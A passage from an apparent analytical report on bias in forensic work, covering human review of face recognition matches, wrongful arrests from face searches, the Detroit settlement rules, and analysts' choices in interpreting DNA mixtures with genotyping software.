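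Deferring to the software is easiest to justify at a passport gate, where it compares a traveller with one good photograph and the agency knows the software's error rate. It is much harder to justify in a police search that starts with a poor image and may return only innocent people. In either case, a reviewer who defers should say so, because the result then comes from the software alone, without a second opinion.

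### Training and selecting reviewers

In the experiment by White and colleagues, the facial examiners scored about 21 percentage points higher than the passport officers, which suggests that skilled reviewers help. Most of their advantage came from choosing fewer wrong faces, and they missed the right one about as often as everyone else. But there were only seven examiners, and the experiment does not show what made them better. They had more training, worked alongside other specialists and may have stayed in the job because they were good at it.

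The evidence that training alone helps is weak. Stewart and Kukucka describe its benefits as small and inconsistent, and White and colleagues note that some recommended comparison methods have failed to improve accuracy. Telling people whether their answers were right looks more promising, so an investigator who rarely learns whether an identification was correct could review thousands of candidate lists without improving.

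White and colleagues propose that agencies also select reviewers by testing them, since people differ widely in how well they match faces and the differences are stable. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes a test that reproduces the passport office's candidate-list task, using photographs from a database of 17,607 consenting Australians. Agencies could have used such a test to identify the officers who scored near 20 percent.

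More skilled reviewers may still be biased. Stewart and Kukucka cite a 2019 experiment by van den Eeden and colleagues in which misleading information influenced experienced crime scene investigators as much as it did students. No comparable experiment has established whether a high score or a criminal record influences trained facial examiners less than it does novices. Examiners might make fewer errors only because they find fewer faces ambiguous, and still be influenced when they are unsure.

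### Acting on live alerts

Police also use face recognition on live video. Software compares the faces of people passing by with a watchlist and alerts an officer when a similarity score exceeds a set threshold. The officer then has to compare two images before the person walks away. Fysh and Bindemann report that people become worse at spotting mismatched faces under time pressure and during long sessions, both of which are likely in a live operation.

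Most people who pass the camera are not on the watchlist, so even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose a camera scans 50,000 people, five of whom are wanted. If the software detects all five but wrongly flags one in every 10,000 of the others, it will produce about ten alerts, and half of them will be false.

Fussey and Murray observed six trial deployments by London's Metropolitan Police for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019). They described a "presumption to intervene", meaning officers tended to treat an alert as a reason to stop someone, although the decision was supposed to be theirs. Officers judged 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to act on. They lost four of those people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed 14 of the 22 were not the person on the watchlist.

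Human review let many false alerts through, but the officers did not obey the software automatically, since they rejected 16 alerts. The 14 mistaken stops do not prove automation bias, because some of the faces may have looked alike enough to mislead anyone. An officer may also reasonably require less certainty for a brief identity check than for an arrest, although the person stopped suffers the consequences of a mistake. The figures come from older software, so they cannot be used to estimate how many alerts are false today.

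More accurate software will reduce the number of false alerts, but it may make officers worse at spotting the ones that remain. White and colleagues cite laboratory research on identity checks in which people detected mismatches less accurately when only 10 percent of the pairs were mismatches. An officer who has seen dozens of correct alerts in a row has good reason to trust the next one and little recent practice in rejecting false alerts.

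## How an algorithmic lead narrows an investigation

When a reviewer passes a candidate's name from a face search to a detective, the name can influence whose phone records the detective requests, which witnesses they interview and when they stop looking for other suspects. This can happen even if the detective never studies the photographs closely.

### Tunnel vision and escalation of commitment

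Tunnel vision is the tendency to settle on one suspect, then select the evidence that supports a conviction and discount the rest. Findley and Scott argued in *The Multiple Dimensions of Tunnel Vision in Criminal Cases* (2006) that the criminal justice system sometimes demands or teaches it as policy. But detectives have limited time and must eventually focus on someone. Focusing on one suspect becomes a fault when the reason for choosing that suspect is weak, or when the detective continues despite good evidence that someone else did it.

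Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course of action because one chose it. Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with 240 business students who played a company executive. Some chose which of two divisions would receive research money, while others learned that a predecessor had chosen. They then heard that the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose own choice had done badly gave that division about $13 million on average, while every other group gave the chosen division less than $10 million.

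Tunnel vision can start on the first day of a case, whereas escalation requires an earlier decision and a setback. A detective who requests phone records for only one of three plausible suspects has tunnel vision. If the records place that suspect in another city and the detective starts looking for someone who might have carried the phone, escalation may be part of the reason. A new detective assigned to the case would not be responsible for the first decision, but would still inherit a file about one suspect. The FBI's pursuit of Mayfield after Spain's negative report could reflect both.

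### Experiments on investigators

Ask and Granhag (2005) gave 50 experienced Swedish investigators and 68 students the same homicide case. Some participants read that the suspect had a motive, and others that someone else might be responsible. The students found the later evidence more incriminating when they had read about the motive. The background affected the investigators' ratings much less, and the investigators tended to see the evidence as incriminating even when they knew of another possible culprit. They may not have been easily swayed by a hint about motive, or they may have presumed guilt from the start.

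In a 2008 experiment by Ask, Rebelius and Granhag, 117 police trainees judged a piece of evidence that either supported or contradicted the case against a suspect. They considered it less reliable when it contradicted the case. The gap was largest for a witness's account and smallest for DNA, with photographic evidence in between. Investigators may therefore doubt an alibi from a suspect's family more than a bank record showing the same thing.

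O'Brien (2009), in *Prime Suspect*, asked some participants to name a suspect partway through a mock police file. These participants remembered more facts that fitted their suspect's guilt, and directed more of the remaining investigation at that person, than participants who had not named anyone. In a second experiment, asking participants why their suspect might be innocent reduced the bias, but asking them to name additional suspects did not.

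Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010) had students read about a crime and choose further lines of inquiry from a list, some of which seemed likely to incriminate the suspect and others to clear him. Students who were more convinced of his guilt tended to choose the incriminating ones. This preference can be harmless, because a DNA test intended to incriminate a suspect can also exclude him. It does more damage when the detective chooses inquiries that would also incriminate an innocent person, such as asking whether the suspect resembles the man in a video.

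None of these experiments used a lead from an algorithm, so applying their results to face searches is an inference. The effects could be weaker with a face search, because O'Brien's participants had chosen their own suspect and may have felt committed to the choice. They could also be stronger if detectives regard software as more objective than their own hunches. The experiments also used written cases, whereas real detectives can return to a file after a night's sleep or a colleague's objection.

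### Robert Williams in Detroit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, helped represent Robert Williams in his lawsuit against Detroit. His account of the case comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), and the city settled without admitting liability.

On October 2, 2018, a man stole watches from a Shinola shop. The surveillance footage was poorly lit, the man's hat obscured his face, and he never looked directly at the camera. A detective submitted a still image for a face search, which returned the photograph on Williams's expired driving licence but not the one on his current licence. The missing current photograph was a reason for caution, though it did not rule him out.

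Detective Donald Bussa later took over the investigation. By then, the department required a second person to review face search results, but nobody had reviewed this one. Bussa tried to have employees who had been in the shop view a photo line-up, which mixes a suspect's picture with pictures of other people, but he could not arrange it. On July 30, 2019, he showed six photographs to Katherine Johnston, a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same footage he had. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already produced a match. She compared the photographs with a still from the video while Bussa stood nearby, and picked Williams. Her choice was only an opinion about the image, because she had no memory of the thief for the line-up to test.

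Bussa wrote his request for an arrest warrant the same day. He reported a face recognition "hit" and Johnston's identification, but did not mention that the image was of poor quality or that Johnston was not an eyewitness. The sergeant who approved the request worked in timekeeping and had no investigative experience. Neither the prosecutor's office nor the magistrate received the video, so they could not judge the resemblance themselves.

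Nobody checked where Williams had been at the time of the theft. He had been driving home from work outside Detroit. Bussa also believed the thief had stolen from other shops, and the licence plate police had from those thefts had no connection to Williams. Officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters on January 9, 2020, and held him for about 30 hours. James Craig, the police chief at the time, later called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy".

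The sequence fits tunnel vision, since each step after the search concerned Williams and none tested whether he could have been at the shop. But Bussa had no training as a detective, according to the complaint, and might have handled an anonymous tip just as badly. The case shows how a weak lead resulted in an arrest, but not how much of the failure occurred because the lead came from software.

### Angela Lipps in North Dakota

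Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota, according to Sottile's 2026 CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*.

Police in neighbouring West Fargo used Clearview AI, which compares faces with billions of images from the internet, to search the photograph on a fake identity card from one fraud. The system returned Lipps as a possible suspect. West Fargo shared the result with Fargo police, whose detectives wrongly assumed that the surveillance photographs had also been submitted to the system. This mattered because a search of a fake card can suggest who resembles the photograph on it, but the person who used the card may look different.

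Fargo police did not send the surveillance photographs to the state's intelligence centre, whose staff are trained in face recognition. Lipps's lawyers say officers knew she lived in Tennessee, and the lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. The police chief, Dave Zibolski, said detectives had also taken steps "independent of AI", but CNN could not establish what other evidence connected her to the crimes.

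A judge signed a warrant on July 1, 2025, and officers arrested Lipps on July 14. She spent over three months in a Tennessee jail before she was transferred to North Dakota. The reason for the delay is disputed. Fargo police said it might have involved a probation violation or a challenge to extradition. Her new lawyer found bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the frauds. The prosecutor told the Fargo detective about this evidence on December 12, and Lipps left jail on December 24, 163 days after her arrest.

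The charges ended, but prosecutors could bring them again. Zibolski admitted errors but declined to apologise, saying police still did not know who was involved. Lipps has since sued the city and the detective for $10 million, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. A face search need not lead to an arrest. West Fargo police had the same search result but did not seek charges against Lipps because they lacked enough evidence.

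### Robert Dillon in Florida

In November 2023, a man tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the responding officer photographed the security footage on the screen with his phone instead of taking a copy. The pictures were low-resolution and showed a partly shadowed face turned away from the camera. An investigator at another agency later ran them through a face search, and the police report described Robert Dillon as a 93 percent match. If that number was a similarity score, it did not mean there was a 93 percent chance that Dillon was the man.

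Dillon lived about 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The restaurant's manager had recognised the man as a regular customer. The man was collecting food ordered in advance, so he might have had an online account with a name and payment details. Dillon's lawyers allege that police never requested those records or looked for footage of the man's earlier visits. Police could also have sought a warrant for the location of Dillon's phone.

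The detective, Scott O'Connell, searched records from licence plate cameras and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the time of the incident. The search could have supported the case against Dillon, so this result was evidence of his innocence, though only moderate evidence because he could have travelled another way. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that O'Connell left the result out of his warrant application, along with Dillon's denial and physical differences between Dillon and the suspect.

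Police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charge more than two months later, after his lawyer provided evidence that he had been at work. Evidence of their whereabouts could have cleared Williams, Lipps and Dillon, and police could have looked for it before arresting them, without having to compare faces.

### Counting wrongful arrests

The Washington Post published an investigation of these arrests in January 2025, which Blueprint for Free Speech summarises in *Rise in false digital arrests undermines trust in the rule of law*. Reporters reviewed 23 police departments and found that 15, in 12 states, had used face recognition to find and arrest suspects without independent evidence linking them to the crime. In all eight wrongful arrests the Post examined, police had failed to take basic steps such as checking an alibi or using fingerprint and DNA evidence they already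 had.

The figure of 15 out of 23 describes how police worked and is not an error rate, because some people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty.

Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, written for the ACLU in April 2026, listed 14 known cases of wrongful arrest in the United States. By June the ACLU had counted at least 15, including Jalil Richardson's, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Alain Vizcay Osorio, whose lawsuit in Kentucky produced a ruling in November 2026, was not on the April list and would bring the total to at least 16. Counts also vary by source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March 2026.

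As with the fingerprint errors that Ken Smith recalled, the known cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests have followed face searches in total. New York police made 2,878 such arrests in the first five years they used the technology, and the ACLU's list includes one wrongful arrest in New York. But dividing one by 2,878 would not usefully measure accuracy, because the wrongful arrest took place in 2025, outside those five years, and nobody has independently confirmed that the people arrested in the earlier cases were guilty. The error rate for searches would also differ from the rate for arrests, because detectives discard many wrong candidates without arresting them.

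Known cases are also unlikely to be typical. Police rarely disclose that they used face recognition, and most states do not require them to. An innocent person also needs a way to prove the mistake. At least six of the 16 people lived far from the crime, which made it easier to show they could not have committed it. An innocent person who lives two streets away and was home alone may have no such evidence. The list shows that these failures happen repeatedly, but not whether they occur in one arrest in 20 or one in 2,000.

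### Why a witness may add little

Police often follow a face search with a photo line-up. The witness's choice is less independent of the search than it seems, even though the witness saw the culprit and not the software's output. An innocent person returned by the search probably looks like the culprit, and the witness is likely to notice the same resemblance.

Suppose that witnesses pick a guilty suspect from a line-up 60 percent of the time and an ordinary innocent suspect 10 percent of the time. A pick then has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.10, or 6. If an algorithmic search produces an innocent lookalike whom witnesses pick 40 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 0.60 ÷ 0.40, or 1.5. The ratio falls because the lookalike is harder to tell from the guilty person, even though the witness's memory is no worse.

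Suppose the other evidence, including the search, gives the suspect a 20 percent chance of being guilty, or odds of 1 to 4. After the witness's choice, an investigator who uses the ordinary ratio of 6 would raise that chance to 60 percent. The correct ratio of 1.5 would raise it only to about 27 percent. These percentages are invented, and the true figures would depend on how close the resemblance is and how well the witness saw the culprit.

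The other photographs in the line-up, called fillers, can make the problem worse. Police choose fillers so that the suspect does not stand out. According to Dillon's lawyers, whose complaint Reason quotes, police pick people who look like the suspect, not the culprit. A filler may therefore share the suspect's beard and build but lack the features that led the software to select the suspect. Global News' *Florida man sues police over false arrest linked to facial recognition error* instead describes fillers as people chosen to resemble the culprit. Even then, the suspect would probably look most like the culprit, because the software selected him from a large database for that resemblance.

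Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the known wrongful arrests to line-ups affected this way. A line-up can still be useful if the witness knows something the search could not have used, such as a distinctive voice or a tattoo outside the camera's view. It can also help clear a suspect if the witness is confident that the culprit is not in the line-up.

### Bias cascade and bias snowball

In a 2017 article, *The Bias Snowball and the Bias Cascade Effects*, Dror and colleagues named two ways bias can spread between stages of an investigation. In a bias cascade, irrelevant information from one stage influences the next, for example when someone at the crime scene hears about a suspect's past and later examines the evidence. In a bias snowball, the influence grows because each affected judgment becomes another reason for the next.

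The case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman arrested in 2021, could involve both automation bias and confirmation bias. Yu and Wessler describe how a bank investigator emailed a picture of a woman suspected of fraud in Maryland to a national list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that the identification came from face recognition, but not who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, who was already a suspect in Montgomery County.

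Passing on the name without its source could produce a cascade, because detectives in the other counties would not know that their lead came from an unexplained face search. If they also treated Montgomery County's suspicion as a second reason to suspect Williams, the effect would be a snowball. Three police departments would then appear to agree on the basis of one search. Detectives also compared photographs of Williams and the suspect and thought they looked alike, but did not check whether she had been in Maryland, and she spent six months in jail.

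Evidence can appear to grow when a detective counts the same resemblance more than once. Suppose he gives a likelihood ratio of 5 to his own comparison of two photographs and 6 to a witness's choice, and multiplies them to get 30. If the software has already selected the suspect for that resemblance, the detective's comparison might add almost nothing, with a ratio of about 1, and the witness's choice might have a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio would then be about 1.5, so the detective would have overstated the evidence by a factor of about 20.

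The known cases are consistent with Dror's account, but they do not show how much bias grows from one stage to the next. Detectives may also agree because they separately made the same mistake. An experiment to test for this growth would have to give some detectives the earlier conclusions and withhold them from others working on the same case.

### Rules that treat a match only as a lead

Many police departments tell officers to treat a face search result as an investigative lead, not an identification. The detectives who pursued Robert Williams and Osorio worked under such policies, as did the West Fargo police who supplied Lipps's name. The report that gave Williams's name to Detroit detectives included this warning in capital letters, but Bussa still described the result as a "hit".

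These rules usually prohibit an arrest based on the match alone but do not specify what else police need. A detective can then compare the two photographs, decide they match and count that as further investigation. In Richardson's case, the software gave an 85 percent match for him, although he lived 400 miles from the crime. The only other investigative step Reason could identify was a photo line-up shown to the witness and his brother, but the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office denied that face recognition had been the deciding factor. Richardson spent 86 days in custody, and time cards showed he had been at work. Davis Vanguard's *Woman Wrongly Jailed for Six Months Over Facial Recognition Error Seeks Apology* (2026) reports the same criticism from David Rocah, a lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland, who complained that the state had refused to specify what further investigation police should do.

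A better test would be whether the additional evidence is likely to point to an innocent lookalike. A line-up or another visual comparison could easily point to one. Phone location data, a fingerprint from the scene or a purchase in the suspect's name generally would not, unless the same resemblance had led police to that evidence.

Courts may also limit what a match can justify. In Osorio's case, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, used face recognition on footage of a man trying to cash a fraudulent cheque. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective told the court he had found Osorio's police photograph with "investigative tools" and that it matched the video. Osorio had been at work in Nebraska. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests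 "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

The ruling allowed the lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether Osorio's allegations were true or what counts as corroboration. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, then eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her out of a photo line-up after a face search. In a brief to the court, the ACLU (2024) argued that an identification based solely on such a search is inherently suggestive. A judge nevertheless dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit, according to Michigan Public's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025).

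### Detroit's settlement

Detroit settled with Robert Williams in June 2024. It paid him $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and accepted rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. The terms appear in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

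- Police may not make an arrest or request a warrant based only on a face search and a line-up. They need additional independent, reliable evidence.
- They may not hold a line-up on the strength of a face search alone, tell the witness about the search or use the photograph it returned.
- Only eyewitnesses may view a photo line-up, and the officer conducting it must not know which person is the suspect.
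- Warrant requests must include a report that shows the probe image, describes its defects and lists how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database.
- The department must audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches from February 2017 to August 2023 and inform prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

The directive attached to the settlement also restricts face searches to violent crimes and first-degree home invasions. This rule would have barred the search that led to Williams, because the crime was shoplifting. Woodruff's case is a better test of the other terms, since police may still use face recognition to investigate a carjacking. They would now need independent evidence before showing her photograph to the victim, and the victim's identification of her would not be enough for a warrant.

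These terms are much stronger than a warning that a match is only a lead, because they treat the line-up as part of the problem. The disclosure rule would also give a prosecutor or magistrate information that the request to arrest Williams left out, such as the poor image and the failure to match his current licence.

The requirement for a second examiner and a supervisor to approve each lead is less convincing. Like the verifiers in the Mayfield case, they know a colleague's choice before they begin, and they judge the same resemblance. The rule on independent evidence also allows tunnel vision, because a detective could keep looking until one more fact seemed to fit the suspect, without checking an alibi. Requiring officers to record how they tested whether the suspect could be innocent would address this more directly, and O'Brien's second experiment gives some reason to think it would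 help.

Stricter rules may also prevent police from arresting a guilty person when a video is the only good evidence. How often this happens in Detroit is unknown, as is the number of wrongful arrests the rules have prevented. Three of the 14 cases on the ACLU's April 2026 list were in Detroit, and all three arrests took place before the settlement. But Detroit had only about one known case every 22 months between January 2019 and June 2024. At that rate, the chance of no new case between the settlement and the April list would be better than one in three even if the rules had made no difference. Wrongful arrests can also take years to become public. The ACLU added Kimberlee Williams to its list more than four years after she left jail in December 2021.

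## Analysts' choices in DNA mixture interpretation

When a sample contains plenty of DNA from only one person, the analyst has little to decide. But a swab from a rape victim, or from a gun that several people have handled, often contains a mixture of DNA from two or more people. The analyst then has to judge how many people contributed and which parts of the result could have come from each. Software now does most of the calculation, but people decide what to put into it and whether to accept the answer.

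### Why mixtures leave room for judgment

Laboratories typically examine about 20 places in a person's DNA, called markers, where a short sequence repeats and the number of repeats varies between people. A person inherits one version of each marker, called an allele, from each parent, and the two may be the same. The laboratory copies the DNA and displays the alleles as peaks on a chart. A peak's position identifies the allele, and its height roughly indicates how much of that allele was present.

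Suppose a mixture from two people has four peaks of equal height at one marker, for alleles 14, 15, 17 and 18. One person could have 14 and 15 and the other 17 and 18, but there are two other ways to pair the alleles. Unequal heights can help, because the taller peaks probably come from whoever left more DNA. If the two people share an allele, however, their contributions combine into one peak.

Small amounts of DNA make the chart harder to read. An allele may fail to appear, which analysts call drop-out, or stray DNA may add an extra one. Copying the DNA also creates artefacts, which are peaks that do not represent anyone's alleles. The most common artefact, stutter, usually appears one repeat shorter than a real allele and can look exactly like a small contribution from another person.

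### Seventeen analysts and a Georgia rape case

For *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, Dror and Hampikian (2011) used DNA evidence from a real gang rape case in Georgia. One attacker had named other men in return for a lesser sentence, and they denied taking part. Georgia law does not allow a conviction on such testimony without corroboration, and according to the broadcaster KVIA, DNA was the only corroboration against one of the men, Kerry Robinson. The original analysts concluded that he could not be excluded as a contributor to a DNA mixture from the victim. These analysts knew the background of the case, according to Dror and Hampikian, who did not say how the analysts had learned it.

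The researchers gave the same charts to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. The analysts had almost nine years' experience on average. They received technical details and the profiles of the victim and three suspects, but were not told about the plea bargain. Twelve excluded Robinson, four called the result inconclusive and one could not exclude him.

The disagreement among the 17 analysts is the stronger finding. They worked in the same laboratory, under the same guidelines and from the same data, so neither the case background nor different procedures can explain their different conclusions.

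The evidence that the background biased the original analysts is weaker, because no comparable group of analysts received the same data with the background included. NIST's *Forensic DNA Interpretation and Human Factors* (2024), a report by an expert group of scientists, lawyers and statisticians, points out that the two laboratories may have had different protocols. The original examination also took place years earlier. BlueSci (2012) reported that there were two original analysts, but it is unclear whether they reached their conclusions independently.

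If one in 17 analysts would fail to exclude Robinson without hearing the background, an unbiased original analyst would have had about a 6 percent chance of failing to exclude him. But a result of one in 17 is statistically compatible with a true rate as high as 29 percent. If the researchers chose this case because its DNA evidence already looked doubtful, they were also likely to find an unusual original conclusion, whether or not bias had caused it. Dror and Hampikian claimed only that the background may have biased the interpretation.

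Analysts can also make this error when no real prosecution depends on the answer. In a 2013 NIST exercise, 108 laboratories looked for a suspect's DNA in a mixture that did not contain it. According to a press report quoted in CSIDDS's *Forensics examples of errors in DNA casework* (2015), 70 percent of analysts said the suspect might be in the mixture, 24 percent said the data were inconclusive and 6 percent correctly excluded the suspect. Dror and Hampikian describe an earlier NIST exercise in which laboratories given the same mixture calculated how rarely a random person would fit it. The answers ranged from 1 in 434,600 to 1 in 1.18 quadrillion, a difference of about 2.7 billion-fold.

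Robinson had received a 20-year sentence in 2002. In 2018 Hampikian, by then convinced of his innocence, sent the data to Cybergenetics, the company behind the genotyping program TrueAllele (Cybergenetics, 2024). According to Brammer's *New DNA analysis exonerates Georgia man of rape after 17 years* (2020), the new analysis found that a random African American's DNA was 1,800 times more likely than Robinson's to explain the mixture, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 0.0006 for Robinson as a contributor. A judge vacated the conviction in January 2020 with the state's agreement (News4Jax, *DNA analysis clears Georgia man who served 17 years*, 2020). The reanalysis is good evidence that the original conclusion was misleading, but the cause could have been the case background, the difficulty of the mixture or the methods available at the time.

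### Fitting the interpretation to the suspect

The 17 analysts did not know about the plea bargain, but they could see the suspects' profiles. *Painting the target around the matching profile* (Thompson, 2009) describes the danger of this. The title refers to a Texan who fires at a barn, then paints a target around the bullet hole. Similarly, an analyst who already knows the suspect's alleles can choose which peaks to count, and which missing peaks to explain away, so that the suspect fits.

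Suppose a marker shows only allele 14. If the suspect has 14 and 17, the analyst may decide that the 17 dropped out. If the suspect had 14 and 15, the analyst could say the same about the 15. Each explanation is plausible, but an analyst willing to accept any of them would include everyone with a 14.

If every allele at this marker has a frequency of 10 percent, then 2 percent of people have both alleles 14 and 17, while 19 percent have at least one 14. An analyst who includes the suspect by assuming drop-out, but reports the 2 percent figure, makes a coincidental match seem 9.5 times rarer than it is. Doing this at five such markers would exaggerate the rarity by a factor of about 77,000.

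The suspect may still have contributed to the mixture, since drop-out does occur, but the statistic describes a stricter comparison than the one the analyst made. Green's revisions to the Madrid fingerprint were circular in a similar way. *Mixture interpretation* (Budowle, Onorato and colleagues, 2009) also advised laboratories to guard against bias from inferences based on a reference sample, meaning one from a known person.

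### Decisions before the software runs

Probabilistic genotyping software estimates how well different combinations of people's alleles would explain the peaks and calculates a likelihood ratio for a suspect. It treats drop-out more consistently because it applies the same model to the suspect and to unknown people. But the result still depends on what the analyst enters.

The analyst first decides which peaks to keep. Many laboratories set a minimum height, the analytical threshold, and treat anything lower as noise. Raising the threshold excludes more noise but also loses more real alleles. The analyst may then remove peaks above the threshold that look like artefacts. If a laboratory interprets mixtures of no more than four people, removing one peak can determine whether it interprets the sample.

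The analyst often also estimates how many people contributed DNA. A basic method is to take the largest number of peaks at any marker, divide it by two and round up, so five peaks imply at least three people. Drop-out and shared alleles can make the estimate too low, and stutter can make it too high. Peaks below the threshold also influence some analysts, who have supposedly ruled them out as evidence.

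Analysts must also decide whose DNA to assume is present and which hypotheses to compare. In a swab from a victim's body, for example, they can usually assume the victim's DNA is present and examine what remains.

A simplified example shows how much these inputs can matter. A marker has tall peaks at alleles A, B and C and a small one at D that might be stutter. Each allele has a frequency of 10 percent, and the suspect has two copies of A. The calculation ignores peak heights, drop-out and stray DNA. The alternative hypothesis is that an unknown, unrelated person contributed to the mixture in the suspect's place.

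| Treatment of D | Number of contributors | Profile assumed present | Likelihood ratio for the suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real allele | Two | None | 0 |
| Real allele | Three | None | 3.8 |
| Artefact | Two | None | 5.6 |
| Artefact | Two | A victim with B and C | 20 |

If D is a real allele and there are only two contributors, the suspect is excluded, because the other person would have to supply B, C and D, and a person normally has at most two alleles at a locus. If the analyst assumes a third contributor, the same evidence weakly supports the claim that the suspect contributed. If D is an artefact and there are two contributors, the second person must have B and C, which has a probability of 0.02. The probability that two unknown people would produce exactly A, B and C is 0.0036, so the evidence is 5.6 times as probable if the suspect contributed (0.02 divided by 0.0036).

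Real software would use the peak heights to calculate how plausible each of these explanations is, and it would allow a small chance that D came from stray DNA. But it combines many markers, so differences can accumulate. If ten markers all looked like the last two rows, assuming the victim's presence would multiply the final likelihood ratio by about 366,000.

The choice of hypotheses can also make weak evidence against a suspect look strong. NIST gives the example of a knife found after a stabbing, with DNA from two people on the blade. An analyst could ask whether the DNA came from the victim and the suspect or from two unknown people. If the likelihood ratio for the victim is 1 billion and, once the victim's presence is assumed, the ratio for the suspect is only 2, the combined ratio is 2 billion, almost all of it due to the victim. A jury could easily mistake that number for powerful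 evidence against the suspect.

### A mixture that incriminated relatives

Kalafut and colleagues (2022), whose work NIST describes, compared a two-person DNA mixture with the profiles of six non-contributors who were related to the true contributors. When the researchers did not assume that any known person's DNA was present, the six relatives had likelihood ratios from 740 million to 4.07 trillion. Some of these were higher than the ratio for the person who had contributed the smaller share of the DNA.

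The ratios were high because the analysis compared each relative with an unrelated stranger. Close relatives share many alleles, so the profile of a true contributor's brother will usually fit the peaks much better than a stranger's, even though neither person contributed DNA to the mixture. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that either hypothesis is true.

When the researchers assumed known contributors and used the peak heights, they could exclude the relatives. The exclusions depended on both steps, so assuming known contributors may not explain the entire change. To make that assumption, a laboratory also needs the contributors' profiles and a reason to ask for them. In a search of a family home, for example, it helps to know who else lives there. Withholding that information to prevent bias could leave the analyst comparing the wrong hypotheses.

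### Accepting a result or running it again

Genotyping programs also produce diagnostics that help the analyst judge how well the program's explanation fits the peaks. The analyst checks whether the explanation makes sense and may run the program again with different settings. This is sometimes necessary because the program might treat a two-person mixture as half from each person when one contributed 99 percent, or the analyst might have entered the wrong number of contributors.

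An analyst may rerun an analysis that gives a disappointing result but accept a welcome result with a similar flaw. Suppose that three reasonable settings each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly supporting the conclusion that an innocent suspect's DNA is in the mixture. An analyst who tried all three and kept the most incriminating result would wrongly support that conclusion about 27 percent of the time. The true increase would probably be smaller because all three runs use the same peaks, but the analyst would still be choosing a result based on what it implied about the suspect.

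Automation bias could affect this decision too. The NIST group asked whether analysts are more likely to accept a doubtful run when a mixture is too complex for them to interpret any other way, but it did not present evidence that they are. An analyst who overrides the software is not necessarily less biased, since expectations about the suspect can influence that decision too.

### What analysts can decide before seeing the suspect's profile

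A laboratory can set its analytical threshold, the maximum number of contributors and its rules for rejecting a run before a case arrives. In each case, before seeing the suspect's profile, the analyst can remove artefacts, decide whether the mixture is suitable, estimate the number of contributors, choose which known people to assume as contributors and write the hypotheses. Krane and colleagues proposed this order of work in 2008 and called it sequential unmasking.

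The analyst can also have the software separate the mixture into possible profiles, then check the diagnostics before comparing any of the profiles with the suspect's. Some programs can calculate the suspect's likelihood ratio in the same run, but NIST advises against this because the ratio may influence whether the analyst accepts the run.

Analysts may have to change some decisions after comparing the mixture with a suspect's profile. The profile may show that two contributors are probably related, or several suspects may each appear to fit, in which case the analyst needs a hypothesis in which they all contributed. NIST recommends documenting such changes and the reasons for them. Reporting the likelihood ratio before and after the change would also let a court see how much the change affected it.

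Hiding the suspect's profile does not remove every influence, because knowing that police have a suspect may encourage an analyst to look harder for a match. A fixed order also does not make the early decisions correct, since an analyst can still underestimate the number of contributors, and enter the wrong number, before seeing the suspect's profile.

### The NIST group's recommendations

Several of the NIST group's 44 recommendations concern the choices described here, including those for written procedures to reduce bias, a record of the reasons for discretionary decisions and the order in which analysts made them, and clear criteria for rejecting a software result. The group also considered genotyping software that uses peak heights better than manual interpretation, which relies on fixed cut-offs and varies more between analysts.

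The group found only one study, by Dror and Hampikian, of how case information affects the interpretation of DNA mixtures. It still concluded that DNA analysts are not immune to bias, because people in other forensic fields and many other occupations are susceptible. The inference is reasonable, but studies of other occupations cannot show how often case information changes a DNA result, especially in laboratories that now use genotyping software.

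The group also warned against withholding too much information from analysts. At a government laboratory in Queensland, Australia, different teams handled different stages of the work, and analysts processed samples without any case context. The laboratory stopped testing samples with less than 0.0088 nanograms of DNA per microlitre, and the analysts who interpreted profiles never saw them. Some of these samples came from pools of blood, which should have contained plenty of DNA. Analysts who knew this might have noticed that something was wrong. A 2022 public inquiry found many other failings at the laboratory, so lack of context was only part of the problem. Still, an analyst may need to know that a swab came from a pool of blood, even if a suspect's confession is irrelevant.

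A later NIST research document still lists reducing bias in interpretation as a research need. A better test than the Georgia comparison would give all analysts the same mixture, randomly select which of them also receive the case background, and have them record every input to the software as well as the final result. With about 55 analysts in each group, the test would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6 to 25 percent in the share who fail to exclude an innocent suspect.

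## Digital forensic examiners and the output of their tools

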